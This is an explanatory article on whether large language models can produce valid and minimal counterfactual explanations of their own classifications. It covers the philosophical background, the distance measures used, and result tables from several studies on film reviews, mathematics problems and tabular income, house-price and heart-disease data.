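# Counterfactual self-explanations, executable counterfactuals and label flip rates in large language models

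## Decision boundaries and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation explains a decision by naming a change that would have led to a different outcome. For example, a bank that rejects a loan application might tell the applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan. Since about 2024, researchers have studied whether large language models (LLMs) can explain their own decisions in this way. The model first answers a question, then writes a changed version of the input that is supposed to lead it to a different answer. Researchers call this a self-generated counterfactual explanation (SCE).

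A counterfactual explanation predicts how the model would answer a changed input, so anyone with access to the model can test it by feeding in that input. Whether the prediction is correct depends on where the model's answers change. Two related lines of work are relevant to a model's ability to make such predictions. Some experimenters ask models what-if questions about short computer programs, where running the code gives the right answer. Others count how often small changes to an input change the model's decision.

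### A language model as a classifier

A prompt can reduce a language model's output to a choice. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) showed a model a résumé, asked whether the candidate suited a senior programming job, and allowed only yes or no as a reply. Under such a prompt the model is a classifier that maps an input x to a label f(x) from a fixed set. Models sometimes add extra words, so researchers also need a rule for turning the reply into a label.

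*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) opens with a model that reads the record of a 60-year-old man and labels him at high risk of heart disease. His systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) is 135 mmHg. Suppose that, with the rest of his record unchanged, the model would label him "high risk" at any pressure of 126 or more and "low risk" at 125 or less. The model's decision boundary for him then lies between 125 and 126. The boundary is where the label changes when someone runs the model on every pressure in turn. Nobody wrote the number 126 into the model, and it may not appear anywhere inside it.

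If both age and blood pressure vary, the boundary is a line on a chart rather than a point, and the critical pressure may be lower for an older patient. Mayne and colleagues traced a boundary across four features. They built a heart-disease dataset from all 1,936 combinations of a limited set of ages, sexes, blood pressures and cholesterol levels, and collected the model's label for each one. A model's labels also imply a boundary for résumés or film reviews, but experimenters can test only parts of it because the number of possible texts is unlimited.

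A label alone does not show how close the model was to choosing the other one. An LLM assigns a probability to each word it might write next, and the decision margin is the log-probability of one label minus that of the other. If the model gives "high risk" a probability of 0.90 and "low risk" 0.10 at a blood pressure of 135, the margin is ln 0.90 − ln 0.10, or about 2.2. At 126 the probabilities might be 0.52 and 0.48, for a margin of 0.08. At 125 the margin becomes negative and the label flips. The margin measures how strongly the model favors one label, in units of log-probability, so it does not give the patient's distance from the boundary in points of blood pressure. It is also often unavailable because, as Madsen and colleagues point out, many models can be used only through an interface that takes prompts and returns replies. This is one reason they built their test from the answers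 alone.

### The closest possible world

Philosophers studied sentences of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" long before anyone wanted to explain a classifier. Because A is false, observation alone can't settle whether such a sentence is true. David Lewis proposed an answer in a 1973 paper, reprinted in his *Philosophical Papers Volume II*. He considers the possible worlds in which A is true, ignoring those that differ "gratuitously" from ours. Roughly, the sentence is true if C holds in the closest of these worlds to ours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactuals, Robert Stalnaker had published a similar account in 1968, and all contemporary theories let context help decide which possibilities count.

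Two of Lewis's complications carry over to classifiers. One is that possible worlds can tie for closest to the actual one. If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, both might have been French or both Italian, and neither world is clearly closer. Similarly, a patient's label might flip with a 10-point change in blood pressure or an equally small change in cholesterol. There are then two smallest edits and no reason to prefer either.

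The other complication is that there may be no closest world. Lewis's example is the supposition that he is over seven feet tall. For any height above seven feet, there is another that is closer to seven but still above it. The blood-pressure case has the same problem if pressure can take any decimal value. A reading of 125.9 gets "low risk", but so does 125.99, which is closer to 135, and there is always a closer one. With whole-number readings, 125 is the closest that gets "low risk", so a smallest edit exists.

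Lewis argued that nobody can change a single fact about the world and keep everything else the same. A world in which Caesar never crossed the Rubicon must also differ in Caesar's ambitions, or in the orders given in his camp. A classifier's input, however, is only text, so anyone can change 135 to 125 and leave the rest alone, although the result may describe a patient who could never exist.

### Counterfactuals for automated decisions

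Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) applied the idea to automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They read the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as containing no legally binding right to an explanation. They also doubted that describing a modern algorithm's internal state, which can include millions of variables, would help a layperson much. They proposed instead telling people which external facts the decision depended on. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant on £45,000. Knowing this helps the applicant understand the refusal a little better, may give them grounds to contest it, and gives them some idea what to change before reapplying, without requiring them to learn how the algorithm works.

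An explanation of this sort describes the classifier and leaves the world out of it. Wachter and colleagues illustrate the point with someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. That the trust would vanish under another star sign is a fact about the believer, whatever one thinks of astrology. Likewise, if the model would have answered "low risk" at 125, it does not follow that bringing the man's pressure down by 10 points would make him healthier. (The word "counterfactual" also has a causal sense, for what would have happened in the world had some event gone differently.)

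Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, give the definition in its usual form. For an input x, the counterfactual x′ is

x′ = arg min d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The formula selects the input nearest to x among all those that get a different label from x. Here d is a distance measure, and the result depends a good deal on which measure one picks.

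Wachter and colleagues showed how much with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the law school entrance exam. One student, with a GPA of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, had a predicted grade a little above average. They searched for the nearest version of this student whose predicted grade would be exactly average. When they measured distance by plain squared differences, the search returned a GPA of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. When they first scaled each variable by how widely it varies across students, it returned a GPA of 3.0 and an exam score of 34. The network and the student were the same in both searches, and yet a reader of the first result would think the prediction rested on GPA and a reader of the second would think it rested on the exam. As a sensible default they suggested

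d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

which adds up the change in each variable k after dividing it by that variable's median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values cannot distort much. This distance tends to favour edits that touch only a few variables, which makes the explanation easier to take in.

They also thought the nearest counterfactual was not always the most useful. Making the heart patient two years younger might be a very small edit, but he cannot act on it.

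### Valid edits and minimal edits

Suppose a clinician asks the model what would have to be different for the 135 mmHg patient to count as low risk. In Mayne and colleagues' example, the model replies that it would have predicted low risk at 110 mmHg. They judge such replies on validity and minimality. An edit is valid if the model gives the edited input the intended label, and the validity score is the share of edits that are valid. Minimality is how close an edit comes to the smallest one that would have flipped the label. For a valid edit, they measure the shortfall as excess distance, which is the difference in size between the two. With the boundary between 125 and 126 mmHg, three possible replies compare as follows.

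| Edited pressure | Size of the edit | Model's label for it | Valid? | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 25 | low risk | yes | 15 |
| 125 | 10 | low risk | yes | 0 |
| 130 | 5 | high risk | no | not defined |

The reply of 110 is true, but a clinician will naturally take it to mean that the label changes at about 110, and will wrongly conclude that the model would still call this man high risk at 120. If the clinician sets a treatment target by the reply, the patient has to lose 25 points when losing 10 would have changed the label.

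The reply of 130 is false, and it misleads the clinician in the other direction. If the patient lowers his blood pressure to 130, the model will still label him high risk. Worse, the clinician may not run the model for a similar patient with a reading of 128, believing that 128 is safely on the low-risk side.

An edit that is too small misleads readers more than one that is too large. From 110, a careful reader can still place the label change correctly, though loosely, between 110 and 135, assuming the label changes only once. The same reasoning applied to 130 places it between 130 and 135, a range that looks precise but is wrong.

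### Asking the model and checking the answer

Asking the model for a counterfactual has several advantages over other ways of finding one. A user only has to type one more question, with no need for access to the model's internals or for the sort of optimisation that Wachter and colleagues ran. The answer comes in plain language, and it comes from the system that made the decision. Earlier methods for text often used a second model to write the edits, and Madsen and colleagues argue that there is little reason to expect such edits to reflect the first model's behaviour. A counterfactual can also be checked, unlike most other explanations a model might give. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) makes this last point but adds that each counterfactual needs its own check.

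The check that the field has settled on takes three steps, which Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, set out formally. The model labels the input. It then edits the input so as to get a different label. Finally it labels the edited version, as if it were any other input. In Madsen and colleagues' résumé example, Llama 2, an open model from Meta, first answered "no". Asked for an edit of at most five words that would make the answer "yes", it changed the candidate's biology degree to one in computer science. Given the new résumé in a separate session, it answered "yes", so the edit was valid. (Madsen and colleagues would say "faithful".)

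The last step has to take place in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation that contains the edited input but neither the earlier answer nor the request for an edit. A chat model's replies depend on everything earlier in the conversation, so a model that has been asked to make this patient low risk may label a pressure of 130 "low risk" just because of that request. The request will not be present when a clinician enters a new patient's record.

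Dehghanighobadi and colleagues measured how much difference this makes by running the last step with and without the earlier conversation in context. On a task that involved predicting from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, edits by a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model were valid 53% of the time without the conversation and 99% of the time with it. Keeping the conversation can also lower validity. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, it reduced validity from 90% to 77% on a set of yes-or-no decisions about individuals, such as whether to grant a loan.

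The requested edit must also target a different label from the one the model first gave, which may be wrong. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a model that misreads a positive film review as negative. If the experimenter then asks for an edit that makes the review negative, the model can pass the test without changing a word. They therefore dropped every input that the model had misclassified. Kalyvas and colleagues instead ask for the opposite of whatever the model first answered.

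If an edit fails, a differently worded request might have produced one that worked, so the failure is stronger evidence against that explanation than against the model's general ability. A successful edit shows that the model behaves as the explanation predicts on that one input. Kalyvas and colleagues treat such a success as useful evidence about behaviour but warn against treating it as a view of the model's internal reasoning.

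A flip rate is the share of inputs whose label changes after a specified change. The change can be the model's own edit or one made by the experimenter alone, and in the second case a high rate can be a bad sign. For a model's own edits, flip rate and validity are equal when there are only two labels, but they can differ when there are three. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues used financial tweets labelled bearish, bullish or neutral. An edit that should turn a bearish tweet bullish but makes it neutral has flipped the label without being valid.

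## Validity: whether a model's edit changes its own label

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that the share of edits that produced the intended label ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the model and the task. They used a smaller and a larger model from each of the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, plus a Qwen model that DeepSeek had retrained to reason at length before answering.

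The experimenters tested the models on six datasets: the loan-style decisions, the census incomes, the financial tweets, SST2, MGNLI and GSM8K. SST2 contains single sentences from film reviews, which a model labels positive or negative. MGNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model labels whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems with whole-number answers. For the classification tasks, the experimenters picked the target label at random from those the model had not given. For mathematics, the target was the model's own answer plus a random whole number from 1 to 10.

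They asked for the edits in two ways. With the unconstrained prompt, they asked the model for a revised input that would get the target label. With the rationale-based prompt, they first asked the model which parts of the input led to its answer, then told it to change only those parts.

### Film reviews and mathematics

These are the validity scores under the unconstrained prompt, in percent, with the final label given in a fresh context. They come from the first version of the paper, dated February 2025.

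| Model | Film reviews | Tweets | Sentence pairs | Decisions about individuals | Income | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 98 | 86 | 91 | 37 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 99 | 75 | 23 | 84 | 100 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 42 | 65 | 61 | 33 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 94 | 88 | 87 | 90 | 67 | 13 |
| Mistral, 7B | 84 | 82 | 58 | 86 | 68 | 6 |
| Mistral Small, 24B | 98 | 82 | 84 | 84 | 53 | 0 |
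| DeepSeek's Qwen, 32B | 92 | 77 | 72 | 84 | 34 | 3 |

The scores count only the edits a model produced. This matters mostly for the smaller Gemma, which wrote a usable edit for 16% of the decisions about individuals, 19% of the mathematics problems and 0.2% of the income descriptions, so its score of zero for income is based on a single edit.

On film reviews, six of the seven models scored above 80% for validity, but they did so by making large edits. The edit distance between a review and its valid edit averaged 42 to 80% of the text's length, depending on the model. An SST2 review is only a sentence long, so reversing its verdict can mean replacing most of it. On the income task, the valid edits of the four larger models changed only 5 to 14% of the text, but validity varied far more than on film reviews.

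No model scored above 13% on mathematics. Part of the gap comes from the task's setup. With two labels, any edit that flips the label also hits the target. A mathematics edit has to produce one particular number, so if the target is 25 and the model answers 24 to the revised problem, the edit fails even though the answer changed. The models also had to give the answer alone, without writing out any working, and some of the failures are probably arithmetic errors.

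The paper's example contains both kinds of failure. Ken packs a box for his brother. Jelly beans bring it to 2 pounds, brownies triple the weight, another 2 pounds of jelly beans go in, and gummy worms double the total. The final weight is 2 × (3 × 2 + 2) = 16 pounds, which is what a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered. The experimenters then asked the model to revise the problem so that its answer would become 25. It changed only the first weight, from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 2 × (3 × 3 + 2) = 22, but the model answered 26 when it was given the problem as a new question.

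The edit missed its target by 3 pounds, and the model's answer to the edited problem was then wrong by 4 pounds. Validity depends only on the model's answer, so the edit would have counted as valid if the model had made a different mistake and answered 25, and as invalid if the correct answer had been 25 but the model had miscalculated. This rule is reasonable for an explanation that predicts the model's answers, but a low score on GSM8K doesn't show whether the model had trouble writing the edited problem or solving it.

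The request was also harder than it looks. If the first weight is w, the final weight is 2(3w + 2) = 6w + 4. A first weight of 3 pounds gives 22 and 4 pounds gives 28, so reaching 25 takes 3.5 pounds. The total is always even if the last step doubles a whole number of pounds. To find a valid edit, the model had to account for this and work backward, whereas the original question only required working forward.

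An edit's appearance doesn't reliably show whether it is valid. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues compared the average lengths of valid and invalid edits to see whether length could indicate validity. On film reviews, the two averages differed by 81% for the smaller Mistral model and not at all for the larger Gemma. Someone who knew the model well might learn something from an edit's length, but most users would have to run the edited input through the model to check whether the edit is valid.

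### Leaving the conversation in view

Validity on the mathematics problems rises for all seven models if the model can still see the earlier conversation when it answers the revised problem. It rises from 0% to 86% for Mistral Small and from 6% to 85% for the larger Gemma. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues conclude that information that should be irrelevant is affecting the models' mathematical reasoning.

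The model seems to be going along with the earlier request. The revised problem is the same text in both conditions, and its correct answer does not depend on the earlier conversation. But that conversation contains the target number and the instruction to write a problem with that answer, so a model that can see it can reply "25" without solving anything. If Mistral Small's revised problems had led it to the target numbers, it should have reached at least some of them in a fresh context too, but it reached almost none.

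This is an inference. The conversation also contains the original problem and its answer, which could instead be helping the model with the arithmetic of a nearly identical problem. Solving the revised problems independently would help show which explanation is right. If the model gives the target number even when the correct answer is different, as it was for Ken's box, better arithmetic cannot be the reason.

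Agreement with the request can't explain every result, because keeping the conversation sometimes lowers validity. Under the unconstrained prompt, keeping the conversation raised validity in 25 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset, lowered it in 13 and made no difference in four. Eight of the 13 declines belong to the two Llama models, which did worse with the conversation on film reviews, tweets, sentence pairs and decisions about individuals. One plausible cause is that the conversation contains both the model's first label and the label the edit was meant to produce, and either may influence its answer. If a model tends to repeat its first label, a successful edit can be counted as a failure.

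Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, report a related effect in reasoning tasks. Across 11 models and eight tasks, failed attempts left in the context made later answers more likely to contain errors with a similar structure, and performance fell by 10 to 20%. The experiments did not involve counterfactual explanations, but they make it more plausible that an earlier answer can bias a later one toward it.

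A follow-up question in the same chat is therefore a poor way for a user to check an explanation, but the conversation seems to do less harm while the model is writing its edit. Kalyvas and colleagues tried a version in which the model gave its first label and received the request for an edit in one dialogue, then gave the final label separately. This version had the highest flip rate of their three prompting methods in 12 of 20 settings. Its average flip rate across all settings was 65%, slightly above the 62% for a plain request made without the dialogue.

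### Larger models

Madsen and colleagues established the basic three-step test in 2024. Kalyvas and colleagues adapted it to study model size more systematically. They tested four Llama 3 models and six Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models labelled film reviews and, in e-SNLI, decided whether a statement follows from a short text. Each task has two labels, so flip rate and validity are the same.

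The table gives flip rates in percent for the plain prompt and for a prompt that first has the model list the words it based its answer on.

| Model | Film reviews, plain | Film reviews, words first | e-SNLI, plain | e-SNLI, words first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3 | 4 | 22 | 11 |
| Llama 3B | 44 | 46 | 21 | 25 |
| Llama 8B | 80 | 94 | 65 | 64 |
| Llama 70B | 82 | 89 | 87 | 87 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17 | 12 | 53 | 55 |
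| Qwen 3B | 22 | 29 | 55 | 72 |
| Qwen 7B | 65 | 81 | 80 | 85 |
| Qwen 14B | 81 | 74 | 84 | 84 |
| Qwen 32B | 92 | 82 | 95 | 90 |
| Qwen 72B | 94 | 83 | 94 | 92 |

Model size and flip rate had a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean that larger models always had higher flip rates. In a regression that controlled for task, model family and prompt, each doubling in model size was associated with a flip rate about 12 percentage points higher. Kalyvas and colleagues call these figures descriptive because the same models and datasets recur in the analysis.

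Flip rates rose by an average of 12 points per doubling in model size, but the gains were very uneven. Most of the benefit of size in these results came from moving away from very small models. On film reviews with the plain prompt, going from the 3-billion to the 7-billion Qwen added 43 points, while going from 32 billion to 72 billion added 2. Going from the 8-billion to the 70-billion Llama is about three doublings, which would add 37 points at the average rate, but the actual gain was 2 or 3 points on film reviews and 22 on e-SNLI. Some flattening is inevitable because a flip rate can't exceed 100%.

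Kalyvas and colleagues suggest that larger models flip their labels more often because they are better at identifying which parts of the input support their own decision and changing those parts enough to cross the decision boundary. But larger models also follow instructions better and read reviews more accurately, and either could raise the flip rate. With the plain prompt, the smallest Llama changed about half of the text of a typical film review, yet its label flipped only 3% of the time. This could happen even with good edits if the model calls nearly every review positive regardless of the text.

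In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' figures, the larger model had higher validity in 12 of the 18 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model from the same developer, and tied in one. Llama's larger model had higher validity on all six datasets, Gemma's on four and Mistral's on two. Yet in the text of their first version, they write that the smaller models tend to produce valid edits more often, which appears to contradict the finding on size. They also name sentence pairs as an exception where the larger Gemma model does better, although its validity there was 23% and the smaller model's was 91%. These comparisons are a rougher test of size than the Qwen series, because the two Llama models and the two Mistral models also come from different releases.

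Both studies used models from 2024 and the first weeks of 2025, none with more than 72 billion parameters. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the scores above are a poor guide to how often their edits would work. The mathematics scores are probably the most dated, because a current model allowed to write out its working should easily find the 3.5 pounds that Ken's box needed.

### Asking for the reasons first

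Asking a model to identify the reasons for its answer before it edits the text helps some models make edits that change their label, but makes others worse at it. The step seems sensible because a model that knows which words mattered should be able to change them and get a different label.

In experiments by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, the rationale-based prompt lowered validity in 30 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset and raised it in 11. Validity fell from 100% to 46% for the larger Gemma on income, and from 90% to 47% for the larger Llama on decisions about individuals. It rose from 23% to 72% for the larger Gemma on sentence pairs, and from 0% to 74% for Mistral Small on mathematics. The Mistral Small result is best treated with caution until someone repeats it, because only 1% of the same edits were valid with the conversation in context, while every other model did better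 on that dataset with the conversation than without it.

Asking for the words first gave a higher flip rate than the plain prompt in 11 of 20 settings, and the average was 63% against 62%. Kalyvas and colleagues nevertheless write that it makes edits flip the label less often. This is true of the Qwen models with at least 14 billion parameters, whose flip rate fell on both tasks, by as much as 11 points. The 70-billion-parameter Llama's rate rose 7 points on film reviews and stayed level on e-SNLI.

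The method did change how the edits looked. Both datasets include passages that human annotators marked as evidence for the correct label, so Kalyvas and colleagues could measure what share of a model's changes fell inside those passages. Asking for the words first gave the highest share in 15 of 20 settings and kept the edit closest to the original text, also in 15 of 20. A person comparing the edits would probably find these the most convincing. Since they did not flip labels more reliably, Kalyvas and colleagues suspect that their neater appearance comes from the prompt's structure and reveals little about how the model decides.

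Their sample prompt makes this plausible. The review in it calls a film dull and predictable and says it failed to engage the audience. When asked which words led to the label "negative", the model lists "dull", "predictable", "failed" and "engage". Almost anyone who reads English would give a similar list without knowing anything about the model.

### What a valid edit leaves open

An edit can flip a label without changing the text that produced the original label. For example, many models would change their answer from "negative" to "positive" if a harsh film review gained a final sentence in which the writer admitted to joking and called the film wonderful. Every word that led to the "negative" answer would still be there. The new sentence would outweigh those words, but the edit doesn't identify them.

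Another of Kalyvas and colleagues' sample prompts is similar. In the text, an animal is running outside, and the model has to determine whether it follows that a dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field. The model answers yes, which is wrong because the text mentions neither a dog nor a ball. It then replaces "An animal" with "A cat", and its answer changes to no. The edit is valid and very small, but it only introduces a contradiction between a cat and a dog and doesn't help a reader understand why the model answered yes to the original.

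An edit that changes many things at once has a different weakness. In the film example, the plain prompt leads to a review that calls the movie engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. All the criticisms have gone, so the flip can't show which of them mattered, or whether removing one would have been enough. Taken to the extreme, a model could replace every negative review with the words "I loved this film". Its validity would be close to perfect and its explanations would be worthless, which is why a high score means little until one knows how large the edits were. Even the largest models in each family, which flipped their labels about nine times in ten, made only 50 to 59% of their changes inside the passages that people had marked as evidence. (The model may of course rely on different evidence from the annotators, so the remaining changes were not necessarily wasted.)

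Valid edits don't require self-knowledge. A competent writer who has never used the model could turn a negative review into a positive one, and nearly any sentiment classifier would label the result positive. In Kalyvas and colleagues' plain prompt, the model receives the review, its label and an instruction to change what "the classifier" would predict, but isn't told that it is the classifier. High flip rates under these conditions are good evidence that the model has learned what a positive review looks like, but weak evidence that it has any particular knowledge of its own decisions. Trial and error can also produce valid edits. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl et al. (2025) showed this by sampling varied candidates and checking which ones worked.

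Failure can also mislead, because an invalid edit may still help explain the model's decision. The invalid edit that lowers the heart patient's blood pressure to 130 changes a feature the decision depends on, and in the right direction. A valid edit that lowered his age by 30 years might be a worse guide to why the model had called him high risk.

How useful a valid edit is depends on what the reader wants from the explanation. A loan applicant who wants to know how to get approved can use any valid edit they can act on, even one that outweighs the original reason for refusal without removing it. Someone checking whether the bank's model relies on the applicant's race needs to know what caused the refusal. A valid edit that raises the applicant's income doesn't show this, because a higher income might secure the loan whether or not race had counted against the applicant.

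## Minimality: whether the edit is the smallest that works

One more run of the model can check whether an edit is valid, but showing that it is minimal means ruling out every smaller edit, and free text allows too many to try. For a 20-word film review and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, replacing one word gives about 200,000 possible reviews, and replacing two gives about 19 billion. If a model flips its label by changing three words, nobody can test all the two-word edits to rule out that one would have been enough.

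### Closeness to the original text

Studies of free text therefore tend to measure how much of the original an edit preserves. Kalyvas and colleagues use

closeness = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text,

where the edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. The decision boundary doesn't appear in this formula, so an edit can be close without being minimal, or minimal without being close. An edit that changes 40 words of a 1,000-word review has a closeness of 0.96, even if changing a single word would have flipped the label. If a five-word review needs three new words before its label flips, the smallest valid edit has a closeness of only 0.4. The highest possible score, 1, goes to an edit that changes nothing. Kalyvas and colleagues themselves warn against reading closeness as proof that no smaller edit exists.

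### Three tables with every case labelled

Mayne and colleagues avoided the problem by restricting the inputs. They built three tables, for heart disease (described earlier), income and house prices, each containing every combination of a few permitted values.

| Dataset | Question for the model | Features | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Does this person earn more than $50,000? | Age from 17 to 96; 24 levels of education | 1,920 |
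| House prices | Is this house worth more than $1.5 million? | Area from 500 to 10,000 square feet in steps of 500; 1 to 5 bedrooms; 1 to 4 bathrooms; 1 to 4 floors | 1,600 |
| Heart disease | Does this patient have heart disease? | 11 ages from 30 to 80; sex; 8 blood pressures from 110 to 180; 11 cholesterol levels from 150 to 300 | 1,936 |

A template turns each row of the table into a short written description, followed by the question. Once a model has answered for every row, the experimenters know its whole decision boundary. They can check an edit by looking up the label the model gave the edited row when asked about it separately. They can also find the smallest valid edit by searching the table for the nearest row with the other label. The model only has to explain its own answers, so it doesn't matter whether they are right about American incomes.

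The experimenters used two prompts to ask seven models for edits. In the unconstrained prompt, they asked for revised data that would have led the model to the other answer. In the minimal prompt, they asked for the smallest such change, one that would just cross the model's own decision boundary, and explained how to calculate distance. In both, they listed the permitted values and told the model to reply with only the revised data.

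### Gower's distance and excess distance

To compare rows, Mayne and colleagues used a measure that John Gower published in 1971. In their setting, Gower's distance is

d(x, x′) = (1/p) Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ,

where p is the number of features and rangeₖ is the gap between the largest and smallest values of feature k. Each feature contributes between 0 and 1, and the distance is the average of these contributions. Two identical rows are at distance 0, and two rows at opposite extremes on every feature are at distance 1. A change of sex contributes a full 1 to the average. Education levels have an order but no numerical values, so the experimenters replaced them with ranks, from 1 for no schooling to 24 for a doctorate. The range is then 23.

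In an invented example that uses these real ranges, a model labels a 30-year-old whose schooling ended with 9th grade (level 12) as earning below $50,000. The nearest row with the other label is a 30-year-old with a high school diploma (level 16). Only education differs, by 4 of a possible 23 steps, so the distance is (0 + 4/23)/2 = 0.087.

When asked for a counterfactual, the model proposes a 45-year-old with an associate's degree (level 20). This edit changes age by 15 of 79 possible years and education by 8 of 23 possible steps, so its distance is (15/79 + 8/23)/2 = 0.269. If the model labels that row "above $50,000", the edit is valid and its excess distance is 0.269 − 0.087 = 0.182. A reader learns from this explanation that an older person with a degree would have received the other label, but not that a diploma alone would have been enough.

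Ranking the education levels treats every step between them as equal, so going from no schooling to preschool counts as much as going from a bachelor's degree to a master's. Four steps count about as much as 14 years of age. These weights are a convention, and a different convention could change which row is nearest.

Mayne and colleagues averaged the excess distance over valid edits only. They also reported the share of exact matches, which are rows where the model found a smallest valid edit, out of all rows. Any edit tied for smallest counted.

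### Large edits that work

With the unconstrained prompt, an average of 97% of the edits were valid, but most were much larger than necessary. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave a valid edit every time on all three datasets. Its mean excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. On the income data, an excess of 0.16 is equivalent to changing a person's age by about 26 years more than necessary. On the heart data, an excess of 0.50 is equivalent to needlessly changing the patient's sex and raising their blood pressure from 110 to 180.

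Exact matches averaged 2.9%, and almost all came from the income data. On the other two datasets, every model found a smallest edit for fewer than one row in 200.

Many of the edits used the most extreme values in the table. When o3 had to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, in 46% of cases. On the heart data, 34% of its edits were at one extreme or the other. The income data has no such obvious extreme, since the oldest people don't necessarily earn the most, so the models favoured particular ranges of values instead. To reach an income above $50,000, Llama 3.3 often proposed someone between 30 and 50 with a bachelor's degree, which describes a typical well-paid person and contains little information about the original row.

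### Small edits that fail

The minimal prompt made the edits much smaller, but most of them did not work. The table gives validity in percent, first for the unconstrained prompt and then for the minimal one.

| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 27B | 99 → 50 | 100 → 15 | 100 → 32 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 100 → 15 | 100 → 10 | 100 → 25 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen, 32B | 89 → 11 | 92 → 13 | 94 → 34 |
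| DeepSeek's Llama, 70B | 93 → 10 | 78 → 21 | 91 → 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 → 67 | 100 → 18 | 100 → 23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 → 52 | 100 → 19 | 100 → 19 |
| o3 | 100 → 50 | 100 → 40 | 100 → 32 |

On income, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. The edits that worked were close to the boundary, with excess distances of about 0.02 for o3 on income and heart disease and 0.01 on house prices. Exact matches rose to an average of 14.9%, and the highest rate was 31.5%, for Gemma on income.

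Mayne and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between validity and minimality. The task does not require this trade-off, because the smallest valid edit is valid by definition and has an excess distance of zero. A model that could locate its own decision boundary could therefore score perfectly on both measures.

A model that didn't know its boundary could still score perfectly on one of the two measures. For the house data, one simple rule is to always propose the largest house in the table to raise the price and the smallest to lower it. Nearly every edit will be valid as long as the model thinks bigger houses cost more. Another rule is to always change the area by 500 square feet, in whichever direction is needed. This is the smallest change the table allows, so the excess distance is zero whenever the edit flips the label. Validity is low, though, because the rule works only for houses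 that were already one step from the boundary.

The models' scores look a lot like a mixture of these two rules. With the minimal prompt, only 13% of the house-price edits by DeepSeek's Qwen were valid, but about nine in ten of those were exact matches. Mayne and colleagues attribute such results to the models making small edits almost everywhere, which succeed when the input is near the boundary. Low excess distance in this setting is therefore weak evidence that a model can locate its boundary. The measure also leaves out every failed edit, so it can't show how far short those edits fell.

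More capable models did not do consistently better. Gemma, the smallest of the seven, had the most exact matches on income. Of the three models that could reason at length before replying, the two from DeepSeek had the lowest validity on income. For DeepSeek's Llama, asking for the smallest edit reduced exact matches on income from 20% to 4%. The clearest sign of an advantage was on house prices, where 40% of o3's minimal edits were valid, compared with 21% for the next best model.

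### Changing the distance, the wording and the temperature

The choice of distance measure made little difference to Llama 3.3's results. Mayne and colleagues tried three alternatives to Gower's distance: the sum scaled by median absolute deviations that Wachter and colleagues had recommended, a measure based on squared differences, and a comparison of the two descriptions' meanings using a separate language model. Under all four measures, the unconstrained edits were valid every time and the minimal edits 12 to 15% of the time. The caption to these results names house prices as the dataset, but the figures for Gower's distance are identical to Llama's income figures in the main experiment, so this check may have used the income data.

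Mayne and colleagues also had o3 write twenty versions of each prompt, and Llama behaved much the same under all of them. They told o3 to keep any mention of small changes or distance out of the unconstrained versions, so the check tested only changes in phrasing. A prompt that asked for a small edit with some margin for error might have produced edits between the two extremes, and would be worth testing.

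The last check varied temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The main experiment used a temperature of 0 for every model except o3, which OpenAI fixes at 1. Running the other six at 1 changed some scores. For example, Gemma's validity on income with the minimal prompt fell from 50% to 37%. The gap between the two prompts remained for every model.

### Artificial tables and older models

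These tables are far simpler than a real medical record or loan file. Mayne and colleagues see this as a strength, since models that can't find a smallest edit among four features will probably do worse with forty. This is plausible, but the tables also contain every combination of values, including unrealistic ones such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate and a 500-square-foot house with five bedrooms on four floors. A model's labels for these cases may be harder to predict than its labels for realistic ones, yet every row counts equally toward the scores. Separate scores for realistic rows would show how much the unrealistic ones affect the results.

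Some evidence from more realistic text supports this. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. After a model chose an answer, they asked it for the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a specific different answer correct. An attempt counted as valid if the model's answer switched to the target and the change was plausible and limited. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid.

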